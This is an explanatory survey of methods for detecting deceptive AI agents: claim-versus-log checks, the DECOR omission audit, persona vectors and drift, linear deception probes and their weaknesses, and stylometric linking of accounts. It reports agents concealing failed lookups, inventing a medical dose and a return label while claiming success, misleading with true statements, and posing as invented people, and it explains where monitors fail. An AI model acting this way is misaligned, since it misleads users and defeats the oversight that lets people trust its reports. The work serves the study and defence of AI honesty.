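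When agents couldn't open the file that was supposed to contain the answer, they concealed the problem in 62.5 percent of cases on average, ranging from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi K2. In one medical task, the agent's log contained "Dose found: None", but the agent still gave the user a specific dose. When the user asked for a document that didn't exist, agents invented it and saved it under the requested name in 45 percent of cases. Whenever GPT-5 invented a document, it labelled the file as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not describe current models.

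The wording of the request strongly affected how often the models concealed problems. Some tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which may have left little room to report a problem. Dropping this requirement cut one DeepSeek model's concealment rate from 87.5 to 47.5 percent. In a separate test, telling three models not to guess and to report any problem lowered their rates from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. The researchers suspect that training rewards answers that look complete more than it rewards admitting failure. If so, the models could give false reports without planning to deceive anyone, though the reports would be just as dangerous to a patient.

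A monitor can compare an agent's messages with a tool's log entries more easily than it can compare the agent's public and confidential answers. The log entries aren't written to please anyone, so the monitor doesn't have to decide which of two messages is sincere.

### Misleading with true statements

The main objection to comparing claims is that an agent can mislead with true statements, which is called paltering. The pump agent did this when it told the customer only that it had snowed on Monday and that the pump was on its way. It could tell the engineer about the software fault without contradicting either statement.

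Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, studied this kind of deception in a text-based adventure game. They built an adviser to steer players, which were also language models, towards choices that conflicted with the players' assigned values. Players acted in line with those values in 39.3 percent of games without the adviser and 32.0 percent with it. Starace and Soule classified 88.5 percent of the adviser's replies as misdirection, meaning true statements that drew attention to the wrong option, and 10.5 percent as fabrication. They conclude that a fact-checker would miss most of the deception.

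The 88.5 percent figure needs some caution. In the abstract, it describes successful deceptions, but in the results, it covers all 35,369 replies, including those the player ignored. Some of the "true" statements are also doubtful. In one example, a player asks how far away a knight is, and the adviser replies that joining the knight's patrols would bring a steady income and might uncover treasure. The part of the scene printed in the paper mentions neither. Because Starace and Soule designed the adviser so that no part of it was asked to lie, the result shows that misdirection can work, but not how often agents would choose it on their own.

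Selection can also vary with the reader without anyone designing it to. *Same question, different history* (2026) analysed 75,896 answers from 11 models about disputed historical credit. The language of the question changed which claimant the models put forward, but only 4.6 percent of answers left out every rival. Two people asking in different languages could therefore end up favouring different claimants, even though both answers acknowledged the dispute and a monitor looking only for contradictions would usually find none.

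#### Auditing what an answer leaves out

Information manipulation theory, which the communication researcher Steven McCornack set out in 1992, describes how people deceive by manipulating information, often without inventing any. They can leave out or bury a fact (quantity), falsify it (quality), change the subject (relation) or express it obscurely (manner). *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) turned the theory into an auditing method that compares an agent's answer with the information the agent had.

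DECOR first uses a language model to break that information into single facts and weight each by its importance to the task, from 1 to 3 (decisive). The model then scores how far the answer manipulates each fact in each of the four ways, on a scale of 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. Finally, DECOR averages the four scores for each fact and takes a weighted average over all the facts:

deception index = sum of (weight × average score) / sum of weights

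Plausible scores for the pump agent's two true sentences would be as follows.

| Fact in the agent's records | Weight | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software dropped the order | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The roads stayed open | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The pump is on its way | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It snowed on Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

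The index is (3 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.25) / 9 = 0.25. If the agent had also stated that snow caused the delay, the quality score in the first row would be 1 and the index would rise to 0.33. DECOR thus detects the misleading answer even though every sentence in it is true. However, a fact that the agent omits completely, without manipulating it in any other way, scores only 0.25, so one decisive omission may barely raise the average if the agent reports many other facts correctly.

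Cai and colleagues tested DECOR on 600 answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written in scenarios with pressure to deceive, such as a financial adviser with a reason to play down risk. Two people had labelled each answer. DECOR gave a random deceptive answer a higher score than a random honest one 93.5 percent of the time. The best rival method, which is much simpler, reached 93.1 percent, so the detailed audit added little accuracy. The audit does have the advantage of identifying which fact the agent manipulated and how, which a person can check. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor instead of GPT-4o, DECOR's figure rose to 97.4 percent.

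Longer conversations were much harder. On 47 dialogues of up to ten rounds, DECOR scored 65.4 percent, where guessing would score 50. The best rival scored 59.7 percent, but the sample is too small to support a strong conclusion about the difference.

The tests also don't show how well DECOR detects deceptive answers that use only true statements, because Cai and colleagues don't report those answers separately. Accuracy fell further when the researchers removed falsification than when they removed any of the other three kinds of manipulation, which suggests that many of the deceptive answers contained something false.

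DECOR compares one answer with the agent's information, but a monitor could run it on the messages to every reader. The monitor would have to weight the facts separately for each reader. The engineer needs to know when the software failed, which hardly matters to the customer. She needs to know that the company was at fault, because her refund depends on it. An omission is most suspicious when the agent leaves a fact out of its message to the reader who could use it against the agent's goal.

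This kind of audit is only as reliable as the records it uses. In tests by Guo and colleagues, some agents invented a missing document and then analysed it as if it were real. If a monitor checked answers against the invented document, an answer that repeated it accurately would score zero for deception.

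## The view that monitors should track the model's persona

A monitor with access to the model itself, and not just its messages, can look for a common cause of the wording and the claims. On this view, that cause is the model's persona, and a change of wording is only a symptom. If the pump company's agent shifts from the persona of a helpful assistant to that of a manager protecting the company, its tone will probably change, and it may also start blaming the snow, because such a manager would. The monitor should therefore watch for the change of persona, which matters even if the tone stays friendly.

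In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) showed that shifting a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) can alter both how it writes and who it says it is. They told Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name. It normally answered that it was Qwen. When they shifted its activations away from those of its default character, it introduced itself as "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer". When they shifted them further, it spoke like a mystic and prayed to "the god of the code". This shows that a change of persona can change the register, but not that most changes of register come about this way. A model can also change register while keeping the same persona, for example when it explains a biopsy to a surgeon and then to a child.

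### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is the fullest statement of the theory. It starts from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Knowing who someone is and what they want helps to predict what they will write next, so the model learns to simulate many characters. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives an example of how well this works. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B identified a journalist from 143 words of an article he wrote after the model's release.

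Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with it. According to the theory, the Assistant's traits largely explain how the system behaves. Marks and colleagues compare the underlying model to an author. It may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the model, but it makes sense to discuss those of a character in its story.

The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, an effect in which models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. According to the theory, a malicious person might slip security holes into someone's code, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The same examples don't have this effect when the prompts explicitly request insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. Since the code is the same in both cases, it is hard to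 attribute the change to the code itself.

A company that wants its agent to keep instructions secret could train it to answer "I don't know" or "I can't say" when asked about them. Based on the theory, Marks and colleagues expect training on the first answer, which is false, to produce a character more willing to lie in general.

Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human, which makes sense if they draw on human characters. Claude has explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A monitor might flag this message as evidence of a plan to pass as human, but the model may just have been writing as a human character.

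Evidence from inside the models also supports this view. Most of the internal features that researchers can identify in a finished assistant existed before its assistant training, and one study found that under 1 percent were new. Marks and colleagues warn that features from before this training may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would overlook many of the new ones.

#### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

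Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a system's agency belongs to the Assistant. They define agency as having preferences about the future and choosing actions for their consequences. On the "operating system" view, the underlying model only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. On the "shoggoth" view, the model has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate "router" view holds that training may add a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. Such a mechanism might, for example, switch to whichever persona keeps the user talking, even though none of the personas has that aim.

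One experiment shows why the question is hard to settle. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before assistant training, the model showed no such preference across 50 versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences thus affected text it was not supposed to be writing. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say the model itself has acquired those preferences, while supporters of the operating-system view can say the Assistant's traits have leaked into the simulated user.

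A router that switches between personas could deceive people without any persona lying. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might play Alice, who knows the results and lies, or it might switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who truthfully says he doesn't know. The user is equally misled either way. A lie detector might find nothing wrong with Bob's answer, but a monitor that tracked personas could detect the switch. The example is hypothetical, but it is a good argument for monitoring the persona as well as the truth of each statement.

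### How a persona vector works

To track a persona, a monitor needs a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

To measure sycophancy, researchers first have the model answer a set of questions while playing a flatterer, and again while playing someone blunt. Subtracting the average activations for the blunt answers from those for the flattering ones gives the persona vector, much as Fuentes and Mueller found their direction for expertise. To score a new answer, they project its activations onto this vector, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results:

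score = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Real activations have thousands of positions, but two are enough for an example. If the flattering answers average (3, 4) and the blunt ones (1, 4), the vector is (2, 0). A new answer with activations (2.5, 7) scores 5, and one with (1.5, 7) scores 3, so the first is more sycophantic by this measure. The second position, which might represent the topic, doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both groups.

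The method therefore depends on the two groups differing only in the trait. If the flattering answers were also warmer or longer, the vector would partly measure warmth or length. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers mainly average over the tokens (words and word fragments) of the response. A persona vector built this way may partly measure the response's wording, although it was meant to measure the persona behind it.

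### How well persona vectors track traits

Chen and colleagues built vectors for traits including sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, instructions, examples and training data could all move a model along these vectors, and adding a vector to the model's activations produced the matching behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors built for roles such as sceptic and judge steered sycophancy about as well as vectors built for that purpose.

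But the signal is small compared with everything else in the activations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) tested models in 948 situations involving social pressure, with three sycophantic personas and a neutral one. Activations for the same situation under two different personas had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. To isolate the persona's effect, the researchers had to subtract the neutral activations for the same situation. A monitor could do this only by rerunning each of the agent's tasks with a neutral persona.

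Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested whether vectors made from role-play also work on other material. They compared eight deceptive roles, such as spin doctor, with seven honest ones, such as whistleblower, and did the same for sycophancy. The resulting vectors picked out deceptive or sycophantic answers in ten unfamiliar datasets with some success. They also trained classifiers on only the three main dimensions of variation between personas. These classifiers usually transferred to new datasets better than those trained on all the activations, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and ordinary classifiers trained on one worked poorly on the other. Both models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

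A persona's description can also be informative before anyone looks at activations. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, with a fairly large average effect (d = 0.757). In most of the models, however, adopting a persona often reduced sycophancy, so a monitor shouldn't assume that the default character is always the most honest one.

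### Drift from the default assistant

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model has moved from its default character, regardless of which character it has moved towards. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each. They then subtracted the average of all the roles from the default assistant's activations to get the "assistant axis". Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant end, and ghosts and bards are near the other.

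They then had each model hold 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the users. The models stayed close to the assistant's end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In a separate case study, Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

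Understanding AI explains drift as a feedback loop. Once a model has written something out of character, that text becomes part of the context it continues from, which makes another such reply more likely. The measurements only partly support this. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. This looks more like Bell's speakers adjusting to a listener than like a character gradually changing. The two explanations are hard to separate because the user's messages also depend on the model's earlier replies.

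Drift is somewhat correlated with harm. Lu and colleagues gave models a role, measured their position on the axis, and then asked harmful questions. Models further from the assistant gave harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the role, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but not equally harmful.

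The researchers also prevented models from drifting too far, using a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant axis and τ is the lowest position allowed along it. If v has length 1, the limit is 3 and the activation is at 1, the formula moves it up by 2; if the activation is above 3, nothing changes. Capping cut harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious persona by nearly 60 percent without reducing scores on tests of ability. This is good evidence that the axis influences behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with it, although Lu and colleagues counted harmful answers, not deceptive ones.

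A model's persona can change dramatically without the model hiding anything. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and began to call itself "MechaHitler". Understanding AI reports that the bot's behaviour got worse over 16 hours, while the Grok chatbot on xAI's own website didn't change in the same way. The account on X could read other users' reactions, which may have reinforced the new persona. A persona monitor would have been right to flag this change, even though it wasn't a sign of deception.

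### Stated and enacted traits

What an agent says about its character is a poor guide to what it does. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, asked agents for their opinions on topics such as taxes and how easily others could change their minds, then paired them for conversations. Agents with similar views often agreed, as expected, but agents with opposed views rarely disagreed outright and usually ended up somewhere neutral, even when the instructions explicitly told them which side to take. Two agents who both disliked something also agreed less than two who both liked it. A monitor that looked for gaps between stated and enacted traits would therefore find many of them, even without deception.

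A model can also adopt a persona convincingly with little change in what it appears to treat as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They estimated what a model treated as true using a classifier trained on activations for true and false statements. A detailed prompt made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the right identity every time but barely changed these estimates.

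Training on 300 answers in character had little more effect. The researchers used a scale on which statements the model treats as false typically score 0 and those it treats as true typically score 1. The period's mistaken beliefs rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14 percent of the time when challenged. In a model with emergent misalignment, false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56 percent of the time. A more intensive method of character training produced a similar rate of defence, 62 percent, but a smaller internal shift.

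Two models can make similar false statements in character while differing in what they treat as true. That difference matters when deciding whether a model is lying or mistaken, and wording alone may not reveal it. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their classifier may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

#### Persuasion that nobody asked for

If persona traits drive behaviour, pushing a model towards a persuasive character should make it persuade people without being told to. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested this with various traits, some related to persuasion and some not. Steering a model's activations towards these traits did not reliably make it persuade unprompted, but training it on examples of them did. Training on persuasion about harmless topics also made a model more inclined to persuade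 people on controversial and harmful ones.

The second result fits the persona selection model, because someone who keeps trying to persuade people about harmless things may well do the same about other things. The failure of steering is more of a problem for monitors, because if moving a model along a trait's direction doesn't reliably change its behavior, a high reading on that direction may not predict its behavior well either. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) similarly found that detecting deception in a model's activations and controlling it don't always go together.

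### Linear probes for deception

A monitor can also skip the persona and look for deception directly with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations instead of its text. Like a persona vector, the probe is used to compute a weighted sum of the activations. The weights are usually learned from labelled examples of honest and deceptive behavior, and the monitor raises an alarm when this sum passes a threshold.

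The threshold determines the false-positive rate, the share of honest messages that the probe wrongly flags. A well-known 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reportedly caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a mistake in how the published code set the threshold. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 messages were deceptive, the probe would catch about 73 of them and also flag 99 honest ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

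Results on agents doing everyday tasks are even weaker. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs such as returning a purchase, then put them under pressure or made a tool fail. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own file under the original name, emailed that file and reported that it had sent the printable label. An AI judge compared such reports with the record to decide which were deceptive.

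The researchers' probe for false claims scored a random deceptive run above a random honest one 97.9 percent of the time. But at a false-positive rate of 2 percent it caught only 21 of 37 deceptive runs, and at 1 percent only 7. These false-positive rates are per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns, so an honest agent had many chances to trigger a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on its activations rather than on those of the agents that wrote the reports. This is practical for a company that rents a closed model and can't read its activations. But the probe could use only information in the transcript, such as a conflict between a tool's error message and the agent's report. Its successes are therefore better evidence that comparing claims with records works than that deception can be detected in an agent's own activations.

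#### Failures in new settings

Cooney and colleagues at AISI trained models to keep secrets. One model learned to assume that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. It used the feminine form, "je suis allée", when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when the user asked about their gender directly, it replied that it had no information about this. The researchers looked for signs of the hidden belief in the model's chain of thought, so they had some evidence that these answers were lies and not just trained reflexes.

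The researchers compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 50 percent. A probe of the 2025 type scored 85 percent when prompts told models to lie, but 52 percent on models trained to keep secrets. A newer probe, which reads the activations after the model is asked "Did you lie?", fell from 81 to 65 percent. A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained models, at 82 percent, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the chain of thought showed the model's belief.

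Some of the failure came from the threshold. The older probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than chance would, but a threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues also found, more encouragingly, that across 31 models told to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones.

Different kinds of deception may need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a single improved probe raised the ranking score by only 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. An operator would have to know in advance what kind of deception to expect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail to carry over between types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone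 doesn't reveal the lie, which is when looking inside the model would be most useful.

### When persona and honesty come apart

An agent playing Captain Pump, the cartoon sailor from the company's website, deceives nobody by staying in character, but a monitor that measured only how far the agent's writing was from the default assistant's might flag every "Ahoy". The monitor could instead look for departures from Captain Pump's normal writing. This should reduce false alarms, but it requires a separate baseline for each character.

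Deception probes have a related problem, because they may respond to the role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model would say as its default assistant. Most probes did well at first, with ranking scores between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers and no true ones came with a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

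The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate the true answers as the lies. With a flat-earther persona, for instance, it would tend to rate "the Earth is round" as more likely to be a lie than "the Earth is flat".

A further test suggests why. The model received a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in their training data because developers train models to be honest. (The one exception tended to get things backwards on other tests.)

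Supporters can reply that better training data would fix this. The researchers trained a new probe on examples that included models following instructions to answer incorrectly, and it scored 0.98 in both persona tests. It also passed the bracket test, which they had designed it to pass. But there are probably other confusions that nobody has tested for. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

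Even a perfect probe of this kind would flag a flat-earther persona that everyone knows is an act. Von Klinski and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. Understanding AI makes a similar point about harmful actions, which do the same damage whether or not the model is role-playing. Both are good reasons to intervene, but neither shows that anyone was deceived. The monitor can't detect from the activations whether a customer has read the company's website.

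An agent can also deceive without any change in its persona. The agent with the forged return label may have been the same obliging assistant throughout, and its eagerness to please may have contributed to its false report. If so, the assistant axis would show no drift. Supporters can answer that the monitor should track a trait such as dishonesty, which could rise while the rest of the character stayed the same. That is possible in principle, but the 2025 type of probe did barely better than guessing on the models trained to keep secrets, which are close to this case.

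## Whether a model keeps a recognisable style when it changes voice

The four views disagree partly about whether a model's style does in fact survive a change of persona. If it does, a monitor could link several supposed authors to one source, even when every message reads naturally and no claim contradicts another. In July 2026, for example, a reliable match between the styles of Mythos 5's two GitHub accounts would have given the maintainers reason to ignore the second account's endorsement. If style changes along with the persona, any program that compared the wording would classify the invented developer as a separate person.

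A company seldom needs this method for its own agents, because its logs should record which accounts they used. It is more useful to outsiders, such as websites, open-source maintainers or the auditor who gets a message from "Dana, depot supervisor".

### How stylometry compares two texts

*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) distinguishes attribution from verification. Attribution picks the most likely author from a small pool of candidates. In 1963, for example, Mosteller and Wallace used the frequencies of 70 function words to decide whether Madison or Hamilton had written twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. Verification tests whether a particular person wrote a text. Linking two accounts is closer to verification, because the real author may not be among the candidates.

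The analyst first chooses features, usually the most common words in a collection of texts. Most of these are function words. The analyst then divides each word's count in a text by the text's length, so that long and short texts are comparable. Finally, as in Biber's method, the analyst converts each frequency to a z-score by subtracting the word's average frequency in the collection and dividing by its standard deviation.

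The last step is to measure the distance between the texts. Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, is the average absolute difference between their z-scores:

Delta = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two texts' z-scores for the first word, and n is the number of words. The invented figures below show how many times per 100 words two accounts use each of three words.

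| Word | Average in the collection | Standard deviation | Account A | Account B | z-score, A | z-score, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| and | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| but | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Delta is (0.5 + 0 + 2.0) / 3, or about 0.83. To interpret that number, the analyst has to compare it with other distances. Account A is unusually close to account B if it is typically 1.5 away from other people's accounts, but not if it is typically 0.6 away.

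A common alternative to Delta is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions. *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2017) treats the choice of words, the scaling and the distance measure as separate decisions. In the example, scaling makes a large difference. The cosine similarity of the two accounts is 0.19 with z-scores but 0.999 with raw frequencies, because the frequency of "the" is by far the largest number in both lists and hides the disagreement about "but".

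### Style as a personal register

Stylometry worked for decades before anyone had a good explanation of why. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, argues that it works because writers differ in register, not because each person speaks a slightly different dialect, as is usually assumed. Linguists study dialect by counting how often a speaker chooses one word over another with the same meaning, such as "trunk" over "boot". No other word means the same as "the" or "of", so a theory of dialect doesn't explain why writers use them at different rates. Research on register explains these rates by what the writer is trying to do.

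Grieve compared 130 opinion columns by William Hague with 130 by Charles Moore. Both men are conservatives of similar age and background, and both were writing for the *Daily Telegraph*. He analysed the columns separately with standard stylometry and Biber's multidimensional analysis. Both methods distinguished the two writers and showed nearly the same pattern of differences. Grieve concludes that authors' styles differ mainly because each author writes in a slightly different register, even in the same situation.

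Two columnists are a small sample for a claim about all authors, and the survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) leaves the question open. Some evidence also suggests that individual differences persist in a very uniform genre. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) examined legal reports from the Congressional Research Service, which requires its analysts to write neutrally. The reports still clustered by author, and their subject matter explained only part of the clustering. This doesn't refute Grieve, because the analysts may have applied the conventions of legal writing differently, and he would count those differences as register.

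If Grieve is right, a monitor can't isolate an agent's individual style by removing the effects of register, because an agent that adopts a new register for a persona also changes some of the features that would identify it. Two different authors writing in the same register may also look like one. Gröndahl and Asokan similarly suggest that stylometry may detect "style clusters" that many writers share, and that one writer may move between several of them.

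### One model under several personas

The most direct comparison of personas is in *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), where language models wrote encyclopedia articles from memory. On topics such as Dutch colonisation and the US civil rights movement, each model wrote under a conservative, a left-leaning and a scientifically neutral persona. The personas clearly affected the vocabulary. In the articles on Dutch colonisation, words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" appeared 5.6 more times per 1,000 words under the left-leaning persona than under the conservative one.

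Saeed and Razniewski compared articles that the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had written about the same subject under different personas. Only 4 to 17 percent of all the three-word phrases in a pair of articles appeared in both, but the cosine similarity of 100 function words was between 0.96 and 0.98. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes a model's content and register but leaves its stylometric fingerprint intact.

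Showing that a model has a stylistic fingerprint requires finding more similarity within its writing than between different models, or between different people writing the same kind of text. This analysis doesn't make that comparison, because every pair came from a single model. The similarity scores also seem to be based on raw frequencies, and such scores can be close to 1 for almost any two pieces of English prose.

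A high cosine similarity is weak evidence that two texts share an author. Eder's *Distance Measures* lists how often common words occur in a number of novels, including *The Cuckoo's Calling*, which J. K. Rowling published as Robert Galbraith and which stylometry helped trace to her. On eight of the most common words, its raw cosine similarity to *The Casual Vacancy*, published under her own name, is 0.993. The figure is 0.994 for two novels by different authors, C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* and the first volume of Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Novels are much longer than encyclopedia articles, and these comparisons use eight words rather than 100, so they don't give the exact level to expect from unrelated encyclopedia writers. They do show that 0.96 to 0.98 isn't evidence of a single author.

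In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had six models analyse political statements and compared the analyses using a similarity measure that gives more weight to rare words. Analyses of different statements had an average similarity of 0.104 when they came from the same model, and analyses by different models averaged 0.082. When one model analysed the same statement twice, the average was 0.589. The subject of a text therefore affected similarity far more than which model wrote it.

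Saeed and Razniewski have released all their articles, so anyone could check whether GPT-5 mini's articles under two personas are more alike in style than articles by GPT-5 mini and Llama under the same persona. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about an agent that switches from a contrite volunteer to an independent reviewer, because the personas in *LLMpedia* differed in politics but the prompt told each to write a Wikipedia-style article, and the articles ran to several hundred words.

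*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines changes of register instead of persona. It compares the frequencies of 27 function words in college essays and Wikipedia entries by people with those in ChatGPT's essays and entries on the same topics. The human essays differed sharply from the human encyclopedia entries. ChatGPT's essays and entries differed less from each other, and with one of the two prompts tested, the difference was not statistically significant. With both prompts, ChatGPT's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the human texts. They used "and" more often, and "not" and "that" less often, than the human texts did.

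This study is better evidence that a style persists across registers, because it includes a human comparison. But it tested only one model, so the traits it found may be common to AI writing in general. That model, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, is now very old. Its essays also varied about as much as essays by many different people, which is surprising if the model has the equivalent of one person's style.

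### Recognising a model from a short text

A trained classifier can still attribute text when average similarity is low, because it can concentrate on the few features that distinguish the candidates. Dietrich's classifier identified the source of analyses almost perfectly (an F-measure of 0.978, where 1 is perfect), even for 24 statements that it had not seen in training. Some models have obvious habits, such as GPT-5.2's repeated use of "not verifiable as stated". However, all the models had the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether such habits survive a change of persona. A catchphrase from political analysis may well disappear when the model plays an indignant programmer.

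In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the persona and used texts of only 90 to 220 words. They adapted a separate copy of a small language model to the writing of each of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. To attribute a new text, their program calculates how probable each word is under each adapted copy. Suppose there were only two families, and a word had a probability of 0.4 under the Claude copy and 0.2 under the GPT copy. In the simplest setting, Claude would score 1 for that word and GPT 0.5. The program averages these scores across the text and chooses the family with the highest average. No word can score more than 1, so a few unusual words can't determine the result.

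| Difference from the training texts | Correct family |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| New kind of text, with a persona | 98.0% |
| Newer versions of the models | 84.3% |
| New kind of text, a persona and newer versions | 74.3% |

Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The personas were a patent specialist writing patent abstracts and an online forum member posting questions. Because the persona and the kind of text changed together, the table doesn't show their separate effects. Changing both lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, which is good evidence that a model family can remain recognisable in a short text when it changes voice.

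A model's style changed much more between versions than when the model was given a persona. A monitor would therefore have to retrain its classifier with each release or accept more errors. The test was easier than a real investigation in some ways. Every text came from one of the five model families, and every family played the same persona for a given kind of text. No prompt asked a model to invent a distinctive individual or disguise its style.

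Models are also poor at imitating particular people. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models each read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words, and wrote a new review in that person's style. Most of the models' reviews remained clearly separate from the person's own. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do better, but largely because it reused wording from the reviews it had read. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) also found that verification programs rejected most imitations. These results would help someone whom an agent was impersonating, but they are less useful for exposing an invented person, who has no earlier writing to compare. A model may also imitate two people badly without writing in the same style both times.

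There is less evidence about edited text. Ko and colleagues leave texts written jointly by people and models to future research. Such texts are common online because many people edit a model's drafts or have a model polish their own.

A monitor might ask a language model whether two accounts have the same author. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), several of six leading models confused how formally someone wrote with who the writer was, and three did no better than chance. This confusion is a serious weakness when an agent's accounts differ in register. Labelled examples may help. In Dietrich's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right model for 70 percent of texts without examples and for 99.6 percent with 40 labelled ones, though again the personas did not vary.

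### Why recognising the model doesn't identify the agent

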